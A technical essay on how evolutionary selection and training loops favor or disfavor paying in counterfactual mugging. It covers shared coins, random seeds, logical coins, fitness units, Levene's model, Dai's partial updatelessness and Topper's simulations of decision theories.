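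Brennan and Lo assume that individuals live for one period, make one choice and have offspring that behave exactly as they do. Their result depends on what they call systematic risk, which affects everyone alike. If the risk is idiosyncratic, affecting each individual separately, always choosing a is also best for the population. Ruixun Zhang, lead author on a later study with Lo, makes the same point in an MIT Sloan article: independent risks are already hedged across the population.

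### Partly shared luck

Real loops can fall between these extremes. Agents might share some random events and not others, or several agents might run in each copy of an environment. Frank and Slatkin (1990), in *Evolution in a variable environment*, brought the separate theories of variation into one framework based on the correlation between individuals. As Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, restates it, selection favors the type with the higher value of

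mean − ρ × variance/2

where ρ is the correlation in reproductive success between two randomly chosen members of the type. The formula assumes small fluctuations, fitnesses close to one and no correlation between the two types. Frank also describes 1/ρ as the effective number of independent observations. A correlation of 0.1 therefore leaves as much noise in the payers' average as ten separate flips, however many payers there are.

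At the narrow stakes, where the variance is about 0.011, the payers' advantage disappears when ρ reaches about 0.91, so even a little independent luck lets them spread. If the loop gives a random 5% of agents their own flip and everyone else the shared one, two payers both use the shared coin with probability 0.95², so their correlation is about 0.90. A direct calculation confirms that payers then just barely spread.

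Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, adds population size:

mean − ρ × variance/2 − (1−ρ) × variance/N

The last term is Gillespie's correction for luck within a generation, scaled down by the correlation. With ten agents, this term lowers the threshold at the narrow stakes from 0.91 to about 0.88. Schreiber describes changing the correlation as a way to move between Gillespie's two cases. In a version of the wet and dry example with 500 individuals, selection favors the wet specialist when the correlation in the weather is below about 0.4 and the mixed genotype when it is above.

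Frank warns that the slogan "selection maximizes geometric mean fitness" misleads as often as it helps, partly because a type's prospects depend on how common it is. For example, when payers share a coin at the narrow stakes, their expected share of the next generation rises if they make up less than 45% of the population and falls if they make up more. The two policies still don't settle into a stable mixture, because the swings from a single coin are much larger than the pull towards 45%. Eventually one policy takes over completely or almost completely.

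A stable mixture is possible if the loop splits a large population into many groups, where each group shares a coin, fills the same number of places in the next generation, and sends its offspring into a common pool before new groups form. Biologists call this the Levene model. The groups' coins average out, so the pull towards 45% outweighs the noise and the payer share settles there. Payers would take over with independent coins and one large competition, but here the fixed number of places per group prevents that. A lucky payer in a heads group competes for places with other lucky payers, so a group full of winners sends no more offspring to the pool than a group full of losers. Any training method that normalizes scores within groups could have a similar effect if group members share their luck.

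### Evolved attitudes to shared risk

Economists have asked what attitudes to risk such a process would produce in agents. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that in a fixed environment selection favors the type that maximizes its expected number of offspring. In a random environment, it favors a type that is less averse to risks that individuals face separately than to risks that all of them share. Heller and Nehama credit Lewontin and Cohen with showing in 1969 that a population grows faster in the long run when risks are separate than when they are shared, even if each individual faces the same odds.

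Robson adds that the favored type may choose a gamble that is plainly worse for the individual. Suppose agents with a baseline of 1,000 can choose between two muggings, each with a cost of 100. One uses a separate coin for each agent and rewards payers with 105. The other uses a shared coin and rewards them with 110. An agent that cares only about its own expected score picks the second, since the odds are the same and the reward is higher. But agents that pick the first grow by about 0.25% per generation relative to refusers, while agents that pick the second decline.

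These results come from models in which each individual reproduces once. In *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, Robson and Samuelson (2019) show that when individuals can reproduce at several ages, shared risk in fertility at young ages can increase a population's growth. The penalty for sharing a coin may therefore be different in a loop that keeps some agents for several generations.

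*An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences* (Sadowski and Sarver, 2024) considers agents that receive information before they act. This comes closer to counterfactual mugging, in which an agent learns how the coin landed before it decides whether to pay. In the model, everyone in a generation shares a state of the world, and each individual also has its own luck and a private signal. A plan's long-run growth rate is found by averaging fitness over individual luck within each state, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results over the possible states. The model assumes that the population is large, offspring inherit their parent's plan, and the same decision recurs forever.

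They ask whether the best plan passes two tests. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to do after a signal what it planned beforehand. Consequentialism, in their sense, requires the agent to ignore what would have happened after other signals when it chooses. The plan that grows fastest always passes the first test but can fail the second.

Their example uses an urn with one black ball and two others that may each be red or yellow. The number of red balls is the same for everybody and is equally likely to be zero, one or two. Each individual draws its own ball and has offspring only if it wins its bet. A type that bets on black wins a third of its draws in every generation, while a type that bets on red dies out the first time there are no red balls. But when the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", selection favors "red or yellow", which always wins two thirds of the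 draws.

Now suppose each individual learns whether its own ball is yellow before it bets. If the ball is not yellow, the individual should bet on red if relatives with yellow balls win, and on black if they get nothing. Sadowski and Sarver explain that these relatives are alive at the same time. When there are few yellow balls, there are more red ones, so betting on red makes up for the type having fewer yellow winners.

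A refuser's argument for keeping the $100 is consequentialist in their sense, because it gives no weight to the heads branch, which did not happen. But their theorem doesn't show that selection favors paying. In their model, an individual's fitness depends on its own action and luck, and no predictor rewards it for what it would have done after another signal. If all the risk is individual and the relation between outcomes and fitness is fixed, the best plan in their model passes both tests. So when coins are independent, payers spread only because the predictor rewards them.

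Their idea that relatives receive other signals does help explain why sharing the coin matters. With independent coins, some payers hand over $100 while others in the same generation collect the reward, so the type receives a reward that is only hypothetical for the payers who got tails. With a shared coin, no payer collects anything in a tails generation, and the type has to survive until a later flip lands heads to get the reward.

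### Shared random seeds

A training loop can end up with a shared coin by accident. Programmers often evaluate all candidates with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, so that no candidate gets an easier test than another. This works well if luck affects every candidate alike. For instance, if two payers differ in some other skill, the same seed gives both heads or both tails, and the coin's effect cancels out when the loop compares them.

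Only the payer's score depends on the coin, so the coin does not cancel when the loop compares a payer with a refuser. Sharing a seed does no harm for a single pair, because the payer is ahead by 110 or behind by 100 whether or not they share a seed. It does harm with many agents, because a thousand payers with one seed provide only one observation of the coin, instead of the thousand they would provide with separate seeds.

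Reusing the same seeds in every generation is worse than drawing new seeds each generation for the whole population to share. If the programmer fixes ten seeds at the start and four of them give heads, payers at the narrow stakes average −16 per episode in every generation. Proportional selection with a baseline of 1,000 then reduces payers from 50% to 10% of the population in about 136 generations. Later generations can't correct this because they repeat the same flips. About 38% of random lists of ten seeds contain fewer than five heads and so permanently favor refusers. Rerunning an agent gives exactly the same result, so the scores look reliable.

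Drawing a new shared list of ten seeds for each generation avoids this permanent error and also prevents the decline caused by a single shared flip. At the narrow stakes, two new flips per generation, averaged into one score that all payers share, are enough to make the payers' long-run growth positive. A programmer can therefore keep the comparison fair by testing every candidate in a generation on the same several seeds and drawing new seeds for the next generation.

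### Coins that never vary

Changing the seeds has no effect if the coin is a mathematical fact. In a logical-coin version of the problem, Omega replaces the flip with a question such as whether a particular digit of π is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may reasonably give each answer a probability of one half, but the digit is the same in every episode, generation and rerun of the loop.

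Let an even digit count as heads. The tenth decimal digit of π is 5, so in a loop that uses this digit, the coin always lands tails and every payer pays every time. With a baseline of 1,000 and a cost of 100, the payers' share of the population falls from 50% to 1% in 44 generations. Nobody ever receives the reward, so the result is the same at the narrow stakes and at Nesov's. If the loop used the eighteenth digit, which is 8, payers would spread just as reliably, even if the reward were a single dollar.

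Selection in such a loop cannot reflect the prior probability of one half, because that probability describes the agent's ignorance rather than a frequency in the environment. Selection can act on an average only if the questions vary. The table shows the results at the narrow stakes when each agent plays one episode for each of the first decimal digits of π.

| Decimal digits used | Even digits | Payer's average payoff |
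|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 3 | −37 |
| First 20 | 8 | −16 |
| First 50 | 20 | −16 |
| First 100 | 51 | +7.1 |

Using the first 50 digits would select refusers. With the first 100, payers do better than refusers, and their average gain is close to the expected 5. At Nesov's stakes, payers would do better with any of these lists.

A fixed list of questions has another weakness, because a policy can respond to each question differently. Suppose an agent pays only when the digit it is asked about is in fact even. When the digit is even, the predictor tests the agent by telling it that the digit is odd and asking for money. The agent agrees and earns the reward. When the digit really is odd, the agent refuses and loses nothing. On the first 100 digits at the narrow stakes, this policy averages 56.1 per episode, compared with 7.1 for the payer, so selection would favor it if it arose. New questions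 in each generation would defeat a policy that had memorized the answers, but not one that could calculate them. The questions therefore have to be varied, regularly renewed and too difficult for the agents to answer.

### Hedging with a side bet

A payer could also remove the effect of the coin by betting on it. The LessWrong user who had independently devised the symmetric game that Leong relied on also proposed this argument. Before the flip, an agent that intends to pay stakes $5,050 on tails at even odds. At Nesov's stakes, its results are

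- heads: 10,000 − 5,050 = 4,950
- tails: 5,050 − 100 = 4,950

The payer's sampled gain now equals its expected gain after every flip. At the narrow stakes, the right bet is 105, and the payer gains 5 whichever way the coin lands. In every episode, it outscores a refuser that doesn't bet, so any selection rule that favors higher scores will favor the payer after one flip, even if the whole population shares the coin. If the coin is biased, a stake of (1−p)(B + c) at fair odds gives the payer pB − (1−p)c on either outcome.

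The argument requires an outside party to take the bets, because payers all want to bet on tails and so can't all hedge with one another. If a thousand payers share a coin at Nesov's stakes, whoever takes their bets loses $5,050,000 on tails and wins as much on heads. That party takes on all the risk for an expected profit of zero, so it would normally ask for better odds. Payers could afford to offer them at Nesov's stakes, where a profit of only two cents for each dollar staked on tails would still allow a sure gain. At the narrow stakes, the profit has to be more than about 91 cents per dollar.

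The bet also has to come before anyone knows the result. Leong objected that counterfactual mugging gives the agent no warning, and that an agent with a warning could simply commit itself to paying. This is a strong objection to using the bet as a reason to pay after tails. It is weaker against a selection loop, because the programmer can act as the bookmaker and count the bets in the agents' scores. But to set the right stake, the programmer needs to know p, B and c, and which agents would pay, and could use the same information to calculate the expected returns directly. With a logical coin, an outside bookmaker must be as ignorant of the answer as the agents are, since nobody who had worked out the digit would offer even odds on both sides.

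The bet also does not guarantee that payers score highest if every agent is free to gamble. A refuser that stakes $5,050 on tails gains $5,050 when the coin lands tails, which is $100 more than the hedged payer gets. The original argument claimed only that for any bet a refuser makes, a payer can find another that leaves it $4,950 better off in both branches, while no bet lets a refuser do better than a payer in both. For example, if a refuser bets X on heads, a payer can bet X − 5,050 on heads (a negative amount means a bet on tails) and finish $4,950 ahead either way. For one flip to rank the policies correctly, the loop would have to match the agents' bets in this way. Otherwise, a refuser that wins its bet can still score highest.

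## Episode, lifetime or branch average as the unit of fitness

A side bet makes one flip sufficient by changing the agent's payoffs. A programmer can also leave the payoffs alone and change the unit of fitness, which is what each score covers. So far, each score has covered whole episodes, from before the flip until the money changes hands. It could instead cover only what happens after Omega's request, a lifetime of muggings, or both sides of the same flip. This choice can affect whether payers spread even when the coin, the stakes and the selection rule stay the same.

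### Between updating and not updating

In a LessWrong comment in March 2014, Dai asked about agents between fully updateless ones and those that update completely. Such an agent would still care about worlds in which it doesn't exist as a conscious observer, but less than about worlds in which it does. Dai's example was a counterfactual mugging with a reward of $101 and a cost of $100. A fully updateless agent pays because its expected gain is 50 cents, but an agent that cares somewhat less about the other world refuses.

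A simple way to make this precise is to multiply the heads branch by a weight λ between 0 and 1. An agent that Omega asks for money then pays if

λpB > (1−p)c

With λ = 1, this is updateless evaluation. With λ = 0, the agent ignores the heads branch and never pays. How large λ must be for the agent to pay depends on the stakes.

| Stakes, fair coin | The agent pays if λ exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nesov's (10,000 and 100) | 0.01 |
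| Narrow (110 and 100) | 0.909 |
| Dai's (101 and 100) | 0.990 |

λ can also describe a selection loop, even if its agents are lookup tables that don't weigh anything. For example, a loop has a λ of one third if it favors paying at exactly the stakes where an agent with a λ of one third would pay.

### Where an episode begins

Suppose the population is large, each agent has its own coin, and the number of copies an agent leaves is linear in its score. If every episode begins before the flip, payers spread when pB exceeds (1−p)c, so λ = 1. If every episode begins with Omega's request, the coin has already landed tails. Payers then score w − c and refusers score w, so payers do worse however large the reward is, and λ = 0.

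A programmer might start episodes late to save computing time, since the agent has nothing to do until Omega asks. If a fraction q of episodes begin at the request and the rest begin before the flip, a payer's average gain is

(1−q)[pB − (1−p)c] − qc

Comparing the condition for this to be positive with λpB > (1−p)c gives

λ = (1−q)(1−p) / [(1−q)(1−p) + q]

λ is the fraction of Omega's requests that came in episodes that included the flip, where the loop was scoring the flip that led to the request.

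With a fair coin and q = 0.5, λ is 1/3. In a hundred such episodes, the 50 late starts produce 50 requests, and the 50 early starts produce about 25 requests and 25 rewards. A payer pays 100 about 75 times and receives B about 25 times, so paying is worthwhile only if B exceeds 300. At the narrow stakes, selection works against payers if more than one episode in 21 starts late. At Dai's stakes, the limit is one in 201. At Nesov's stakes, payers still spread even if 97% of episodes start late.

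Dropping heads episodes from the data has a similar effect. A programmer might delete them as empty because the agent takes no action in them. If a fraction r of them remains, then λ = r.

The formula for late starts assumes that agents can't tell which kind of episode they are in. If they can, a third policy is to pay only if the episode began before the flip. At the narrow stakes with q = 0.5, this policy gains 2.5 per episode on average, while a refuser gains nothing and an agent that always pays loses 47.5. The predictor still rewards the third policy on heads, because it checks what the agent would have done on tails in the same episode.

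A commenter on the LessWrong post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends a similar disposition as rational. In the commenter's view, an agent's only good reason not to update is that it expects the policy of not updating to help it in the future, and otherwise it might as well update. Selection would favor this attitude in a loop with late starts that agents can recognize.

Starting every episode just after the flip, so that each agent knows the result from its first moment, is harmless if the loop also scores the heads episodes. If the loop adds the results of both heads and tails episodes to the policy's score, payers gain 110 as often as they lose 100, and λ is 1 again.

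### Scoring a whole lifetime

Suppose each agent faces ten muggings at the narrow stakes, with a baseline of 1,000 in each, and receives one score for the total. If each mugging has its own coin flip, a payer expects 10,050 and a refuser gets 10,000. The expected totals are the same if a single flip early in life settles all ten muggings, so that Omega either rewards the payer ten times or asks it for money ten times. Linear selection in a large population treats these two kinds of lifetime alike, with λ = 1 for both, if each agent has its own coin or coins, but other arrangements treat them differently.

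| Ten muggings per lifetime | Ten flips | One early flip |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a payer's average gain per mugging | 33 | 105 |
| Chance that a payer outscores a refuser | 62% | 50% |
| Apparent λ if all agents share the flips | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The last row follows from the growth formula for shared coins. With a fair coin and one flip per generation, payers spread in the long run if (1 + B/w)(1 − c/w) exceeds 1. This rearranges to

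(1 − c/w)B > c

which is the rule for an agent with λ = 1 − c/w. If each lifetime instead averages n new flips, the apparent λ is roughly 1 − c/(nw). At a baseline of 1,000, two flips per lifetime are enough for payers to spread at the narrow stakes, and eleven are enough at Dai's.

A single early flip also makes selection and learning favor different behavior. Suppose an agent pays the first time Omega asks and, having lost 100, refuses from then on. If its coin landed tails, it loses 900 less than an agent that always pays. If its coin landed heads, the predictor checks at each mugging whether the agent would have paid the corresponding request after tails. The agent would have paid only the first, so it collects 110 instead of 1,100. Over a lifetime, this learner gains 5 on average and the constant payer gains 50. Linear selection on whole lifetimes therefore favors agents that don't learn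 from their losses, even though an agent learning within a tails lifetime would observe only losses from paying.

Lifetimes can also end early. Suppose each agent starts with savings of 300, which rise with rewards and fall with payments, and its life and scoring end when the savings run out. With ten separate flips at the narrow stakes, about 26% of payers run out, and the average payer takes part in 8.84 muggings. A payer's expected total is 8,888, below the refuser's 10,000, even though each mugging it plays still adds 5 on average. At Nesov's stakes, a payer runs out only if its first three flips are all tails, and its expected total is about 54,300.

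When a payment can end an agent's life, paying costs more than 100, because the agent also loses the baseline from its remaining episodes. A fully updateless agent would count that loss and refuse at the narrow stakes too, so a selection process that favors refusers here is not updating.

### Lineages and coalitions

A lineage, meaning an agent and all its descendants, is a longer unit than a lifetime. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post that uses natural selection to study agency, argues that selection can favor what benefits a lineage over what brings the earliest reward. In its main example, a tribe must choose between two places to live, the Gardens and the Heath. The Gardens give a fitness of 10 in 99% of generations and zero in the rest, when the whole tribe dies. The Heath always gives 1.1. The Gardens have the higher expected fitness, 9.9, but a tribe that stays there will eventually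 die out.

Which tribe looks better depends on how long someone watches. A tribe in the Gardens has a 90% chance of surviving ten generations, and if it does, it will have grown far larger than the tribe on the Heath. Its chance of surviving 100 generations is only 37%. A loop that compared lineages after ten generations would usually choose the Gardens, because its scores would not include the extinction event, just as they leave out heads when episodes begin at the request.

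The post concludes that selection favors the Heath only over periods much longer than 100 generations. Over such periods, a mutation that makes Heath-dwellers prefer the Gardens is as bad as one that kills them at once, so selection should favor preventing it, even at some disadvantage. The post admits that the model is contrived and that dramatic examples of such foresight seem uncommon in biology, where the clearest real case is bet-hedging.

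A longer unit of fitness doesn't always bring selection closer to expected return. Ten shared flips within one lifetime raise the apparent λ at the narrow stakes from 0.90 to 0.99, because the loop adds their payoffs before it makes any copies. Ten generations with one shared flip each leave λ at 0.90, and more generations wouldn't change that, because a lineage's size is the product of its growth in each generation.

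*Fruit of Preterition* also considers units of several agents, under the name "coalitional Darwinism". If agents play a prisoner's dilemma in many separate patches, defectors do well within their patches, but patches of cooperators do better overall. A patch may become a unit of selection if it can keep out defectors from elsewhere, police those that arise inside and suppress competition among its members. The members then resemble the genes of a larger organism.

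Counterfactual mugging has this structure if the predictor rewards whole patches. Suppose each patch contains ten agents and the predictor chooses one at random. On tails, the predictor asks that agent for 100. On heads, it gives 11 to each of the ten if the chosen agent would have paid on tails. The reward raises every score in the patch equally, so payers can only fall behind their neighbors, and selection within a patch has a λ of 0. Linear selection among patches compares their totals, which include the full 110, so it has a λ of 1.

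The post gives a rough condition for harmful behavior to persist inside such a unit. The behavior's advantage to a member must be at least one divided by the number of competing members, or chance will outweigh it. Its harm to the unit must be at most one divided by the number of units, or selection among units will remove the behavior. In the ten-agent patches, refusing saves a member 5 on a baseline of 1,000, or 0.5%, and costs the patch 0.5 on a baseline of 10,000, or 0.005%. Refusing could therefore persist with at least 200 competing members and at most 20,000 patches. If members of all patches compete, that means 20 to 20,000 patches. The condition comes from a toy model, so these limits are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, but the range is wide because the patch loses so little when one member refuses.

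### Averaging over branches

A programmer who controls the coin can run each policy once on heads and once on tails, multiply the results by p and 1−p, and add them. At the narrow stakes, a payer scores exactly 1,005 and a refuser exactly 1,000. The scores don't depend on luck, so even a two-agent tournament selects the payer. Two runs per agent are enough, whereas with sampled episodes a payer needs roughly 1,200 to outscore a refuser 95% of the time.

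This becomes expensive with many coins, because each additional coin doubles the number of branches. Ten coins need 1,024 runs. The programmer also has to supply the weights. If heads gets a weight μ instead of p, the loop's λ becomes

λ = μ(1−p) / [(1−μ)p]

With a fair coin and a weight of 40% on heads, λ is 2/3. A weight above p makes λ greater than 1, and the loop then favors paying at some stakes where paying loses money on average.

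The method can also handle the parity of a digit of π, if the program treats parity as a setting. The programmer can then test each policy with the digit set to even and to odd, although one of these is mathematically impossible. No frequency determines how to weight the two cases, so the selected agents reflect the prior the programmer chose.

Running many groups in parallel, with one coin per group, is a less exact substitute. Suppose all groups start with the same payer share x and their offspring mix before the next generation. If each group contributes offspring in proportion to its total score, which biologists call hard selection, heads groups contribute more than tails groups. Across all groups, payers then average 1,005 and refusers 1,000, as in one large population with separate coins.

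Levene's model of 1953, in which every group fills the same number of places, is a case of soft selection. In a heads group, a payer's lead over a refuser, relative to the group's average score, is B/(w + xB). In a tails group, its deficit is c/(w − xc). Payers spread if

pB/(w + xB) > (1−p)c/(w − xc)

which means that

λ = (w − xc)/(w + xB)

This λ falls as payers become more common. At the narrow stakes, it is close to 1 when payers are rare, 0.909 when they make up 45% of the population, and 0.81 when nearly everyone pays. Selection favours paying only when λ is above 0.909, so the payer share settles near 45%. Selection is weak near that share, and the remaining gap takes about 250 generations to halve. At Nesov's stakes, λ drops as low as 0.08, but paying is favoured whenever λ is above 0.01, so payers take over.

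Selection doesn't act on an average over quantum branches, even if the many-worlds interpretation is right. On that interpretation, a quantum coin lands heads in some branches and tails in others, and payers gain more in the heads branches than they lose in the tails branches. But agents compete for places only with agents in their own branch, as they would in groups whose offspring never mix. In a tails branch, payers score 900 and refusers 1,000, and the rewards in the heads branches can't produce any copies of payers in the tails branch. Someone could calculate a total over all branches, weighted by their quantum probabilities, but no process allots places according to that total.

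In a population of 1,000 agents that starts with half payers, at the narrow stakes, payers would take over in branches with about 45% of the total weight if all the agents shared one quantum coin per generation. If each agent had its own quantum coin, that share would rise to 99.3%, because nearly every branch would contain similar numbers of lucky and unlucky payers. With an ordinary random number generator instead of quantum coins, the same percentages would be the probabilities that payers take over, so the difference comes from whether the agents share a coin.

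### Risk aversion and updating

Agents that evolved under a shared coin don't partly update on tails, even though their apparent λ of 0.9 suggests that they do. A simple bet shows this. Suppose we offer each agent, before a shared flip, a bet that wins 110 on heads and loses 100 on tails, with no predictor involved. A type that always accepts grows by a factor of 1.11 on heads and 0.9 on tails, the same as a payer, and declines in the long run for the same reason. A population that evolved under shared coins would therefore turn down the bet as well as the mugging.

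An agent that updates but is neutral about risk accepts this bet, because the bet gains 5 on average and the coin hasn't landed, so there is nothing to update on. The same agent refuses Omega after tails. Offering both a bet and a mugging can therefore help show whether an agent refuses because it updates or because it is averse to risk. An agent that refuses both may be only averse to risk, or may also update, and a mugging at higher stakes helps to distinguish these two cases.

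| Agent | Bet, 110 against 100 | Mugging, narrow stakes | Mugging, Nesov's stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, λ = 1 | accepts | pays | pays |
| Risk-neutral, λ = 0.9 | accepts | refuses | pays |
| Risk-neutral, λ = 0 | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| Risk-averse, λ = 1 | declines | refuses | pays |
| Risk-averse, λ = 0 | declines | refuses | refuses |

Here a risk-averse agent is one that maximizes the expected logarithm of its score, with a baseline of 1,000. Another test is to raise the baseline to 2,000, where a risk-averse agent with λ = 1 pays at the narrow stakes but a risk-neutral agent with λ = 0.9 still refuses.

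Soft selection also gives the same results for a bet as for a mugging. If each group shared a coin, agents that accept the bet would settle at 45% of the population, as payers do. An impatient agent can also look like one that updates. If the reward arrives ten steps after the flip and the agent discounts by 1% per step, the reward keeps about 90.4% of its value, slightly too little for the agent to pay at the narrow stakes. But the agent would also decline a bet whose winnings arrived ten steps late.

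If more than one episode in 21 begins at the mugger's request and agents can't tell which ones, selection favors refusing the mugger. It still favors accepting a bet before the flip at the narrow stakes, because any such bet takes place in an episode that includes the flip. Accepting the bet but refusing the mugger distinguishes updating from caution.

### Dai on selfish values

Dai's interest in partial updatelessness came from a puzzle about selfishness. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai described three ways to design a selfish agent:

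1. Its utility depends on its own perceptions. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to maximize the rewards it perceives.
2. Its utility depends on the state of the world and never changes, but includes a detailed description of the agent from the time of its creation.
3. Its utility depends on the state of the world and changes as it learns. It begins by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who did not make the same observation.

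The first and third designs refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Dai called them reflectively inconsistent, meaning that such an agent would want to change its own design. The second design avoids this inconsistency, but Dai thought it couldn't describe humans, who aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. Humans might have started as the first or third type and later turned themselves into the second.

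An agent of the third type refuses to pay because seeing tails has changed its values, whereas updating usually means changing beliefs. It can agree that the heads branch had a probability of one half and still no longer care about the version of itself that would have seen heads. Its λ measures how much of that concern remains after it sees tails.

In the 2014 comment, Dai also mentioned that concern for others might stay updateless while concern for oneself changes with each observation. Suppose a fraction v of the money's value to an agent comes from what the money would do for other people. After tails, the agent counts the full cost of paying but only the fraction v of the reward on heads, so λ = v. An agent that would give away 30% of its money and values the rest only for itself would pay at Nesov's stakes but not at the narrow ones.

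An artificial agent of the third type would want to preserve its current values by turning itself into the second type. Dai suggested that a human might instead decide that the changes were a mistake and rewind their values. Someone who rewound their values to before their first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai did not know whether people should freeze their selfish values, rewind them or keep a decision procedure that looks irrational.

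Several replies to *Where do selfish values come from?* tried to explain selfishness. One pointed out that people feel only their own pleasures and pains. Dai answered that this was the first design, with its known problems. Another reply disputed the claim that humans can't be the second type, arguing that a goal can point to its owner without describing it. A memory address, for example, picks out the right data as long as it stays on the same computer. This is a good answer to the worry about detailed descriptions, but it doesn't settle whether the pointer, after tails, should also pick out the version of the agent that would have seen heads.

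One example from the discussion involves copying instead of a predictor. An agent is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish agent hopes the copy will choose the two units, but afterwards a selfish copy takes the one. Selection could favor either choice, depending on the unit of fitness. If a selection loop scores the copies' shared policy by adding their pleasure, the generous choice scores 2 and the selfish one scores 1. If it scores only the copy that chooses, the generous choice scores 0 and the selfish one still scores 1.

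One commenter argued that evolution would produce selfishness even if agents started with random preferences. In the commenter's thought experiment, each agent either dies without descendants or leaves exactly one before dying, and agents can spend effort on their own survival or on that of others. The commenter expected the survivors to be agents that help only themselves, plus a few small groups whose members help one another. These groups were expected to break up when a member died or when agents weren't sure whom they were helping. Dai replied that the post already assumed evolution had made people selfish and asked how the resulting selfishness works as a decision procedure.

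The thought experiment depends heavily on the phoenix rule, which the commenter adopted to keep kinship out of the example. If agents never leave more than one descendant, no policy can produce a large family of copies that help one another. But in a selection loop, a successful payer may have hundreds of copies, so a policy of helping copies can spread even if the individuals that help do worse.

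Participants also disagreed about whether AIXI would pay. One imagined a simplified version that considers only two environments, heads and tails, with equal probability. When this agent learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the tails environment a probability of 1 and refuses. A second participant suggested that AIXI would pay if its utility covered all its copies in a multiverse. A critic objected that if the coin depended on the quadrillionth digit of π, which is the same in every universe, no copy would gain from paying. The second participant replied that Omega might ask about different digits in different universes. The critic responded that an agent that learns which digit Omega used has also ruled out the universes where Omega used another.

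### Facts that selection can average over

The examples of episodes, groups and digits suggest that, in general, selection is updateless only about facts that vary across the scores it combines. It can therefore give weight to the heads branch only if some of those scores come from heads.

Suppose each agent's coin lands before the agent exists, and every agent knows its own result from birth. The principle predicts that payers will still spread at the narrow stakes, even though no agent is ever uncertain about its coin. A large population contains both agents whose coins landed heads and agents whose coins landed tails, and linear selection adds up both groups' scores.

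In one variant of the problem, the coin was flipped a million years ago, and on heads Omega would have made the sky green. Everyone who ever lived has seen a blue sky, so the coin landed tails. Selection that began after the flip scores agents only on tails, so its λ is 0 and payers die out at any stakes. Had the sky been green, payers would have spread even for a reward of one dollar. The coin was fair, but its prior probability did not affect which agents left more copies.

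The argument about π has the same answer for selection. Other universes in which Omega asks about other digits help payers in this one only if all the universes contribute to a single population. Within one loop, a list of different digits does help, as long as the agents can't work out the answers. Testing both settings of a single digit also works, because the loop then adds up runs with different settings, even though the digit stays the same.

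Variation is necessary but not sufficient for selection to reflect the stakes. In a two-agent tournament with separate coins, the results vary, but the stakes still don't affect selection because the loop adds up wins instead of payoffs. Soft selection adds up shares of each group, which makes λ depend on how common payers are.

The principle concerns what selection favors, but agents can still pay where selection doesn't favor paying. A policy that evolved with new coins may also pay when Omega mentions the ancient one, because it treats all requests alike. Muggings that use the ancient coin affect payers exactly as late starts do, since they always bring a request and never a reward. Payers can tolerate ancient coins in up to one mugging in 21 at the narrow stakes, and in about 98% of muggings at Nesov's stakes. But an agent that pays only when the coin is new saves 100 on every ancient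 one, so if such an agent arises by random variation, selection will favor it over one that always pays.

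## Simulations and training experiments with predictors

Several researchers have selected or trained agents in environments where a predictor responds to the agent's policy. They mostly used Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent can benefit from its policy in the same episode in which it takes a loss. In counterfactual mugging, the loss and the benefit always fall in different episodes, so these results only partly apply.

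### Decision theories in an evolving population

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulated a population in which agents with different decision theories competed. Some followed causal decision theory, and others followed functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory in which an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a certain output everywhere that procedure runs. In each generation, the program copied 1% of the agents, favoring high scores, and deleted 1%, favoring low scores. It also reassigned 0.1% to a random type.

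In the prisoner's dilemma, 10,000 agents met in random pairs for 100 rounds per generation. Two cooperators got 7 each and two defectors got 4 each, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner 1. Each agent first received a signal of its opponent's type, which was correct 90% of the time. Causal decision theorists always defected, functional decision theorists cooperated only if the signal indicated one of their own kind, and a third type always cooperated. When the three types began in equal numbers, functional decision theorists had an expected score of 6.8 per round, against 6.1 for causal decision theorists and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators, and they came to dominate the population. The signal had to be about 65% accurate for this to happen. At 60% or below, functional decision theorists always defected and did no better than causal ones.

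Functional decision theorists also won when they started as a small minority, which Topper takes to show that a population of causal decision theorists is open to invasion. But while functional decision theorists were rare, they seldom met one another, so they defected and scored the same as other defectors. They began to cooperate only when they were about as common as causal decision theorists. With mutation switched off, the ratio stayed at around nine to one. Random reassignment through mutation, not selection, must therefore have made them common enough to benefit from cooperating.

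The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is closer to counterfactual mugging, because the agent sees what the predictor has done before choosing. Topper used 3,000 agents, half of each type. Each agent faced a 99% accurate predictor for 100 rounds per generation. The smaller prize was 1,000, and the larger prize of 10,000 depended on the prediction. Functional decision theorists declined the smaller prize and had an expected return of 9,910 per round, while causal decision theorists took both boxes for an expected return of 1,100. Functional decision theorists took over so quickly that even a population that started with none of them reached the same result after 200 generations.

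Topper then drew the prizes at random from 1 to 1,000,000 and the accuracy from 50% to 100%. Functional decision theorists quickly dominated in three of six runs. This doesn't mean that causal decision theorists did better in the other three. When the predictor is too inaccurate or the prizes are too close together, functional decision theorists take both boxes too, and selection has no difference in behavior to act on. With accuracy a, leaving the smaller prize has the higher expected return only if

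smaller prize / larger prize < 2 − 1/a

If the two prizes are independent uniform draws, about 61% of random games meet this condition, so three out of six is unsurprising.

Adding up 100 rounds removes most of the luck from these scores. At the original prizes, an agent that leaves the 1,000 totals about 991,000 per generation, with a standard deviation of about 9,000. One that takes both boxes totals about 110,000, with a standard deviation of about 10,000. Luck matters little even in single rounds, where an agent that takes both boxes outscores one that doesn't only 1% of the time.

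Topper did not test counterfactual mugging, where the number of rounds would matter much more. Suppose the same program ran it at the narrow stakes with separate coins and a baseline of 1,000, and deleted agents with probability proportional to one over their score. With one round per generation, payers would lose ground to refusers. They would be 0.5% more likely to be copied but 0.6% more likely to be deleted, because a score of 900 raises the risk of deletion by more than a score of 1,110 lowers it. With 100 rounds, payers would be about 0.5% more likely than refusers to be copied and 0.5% less likely to be deleted.

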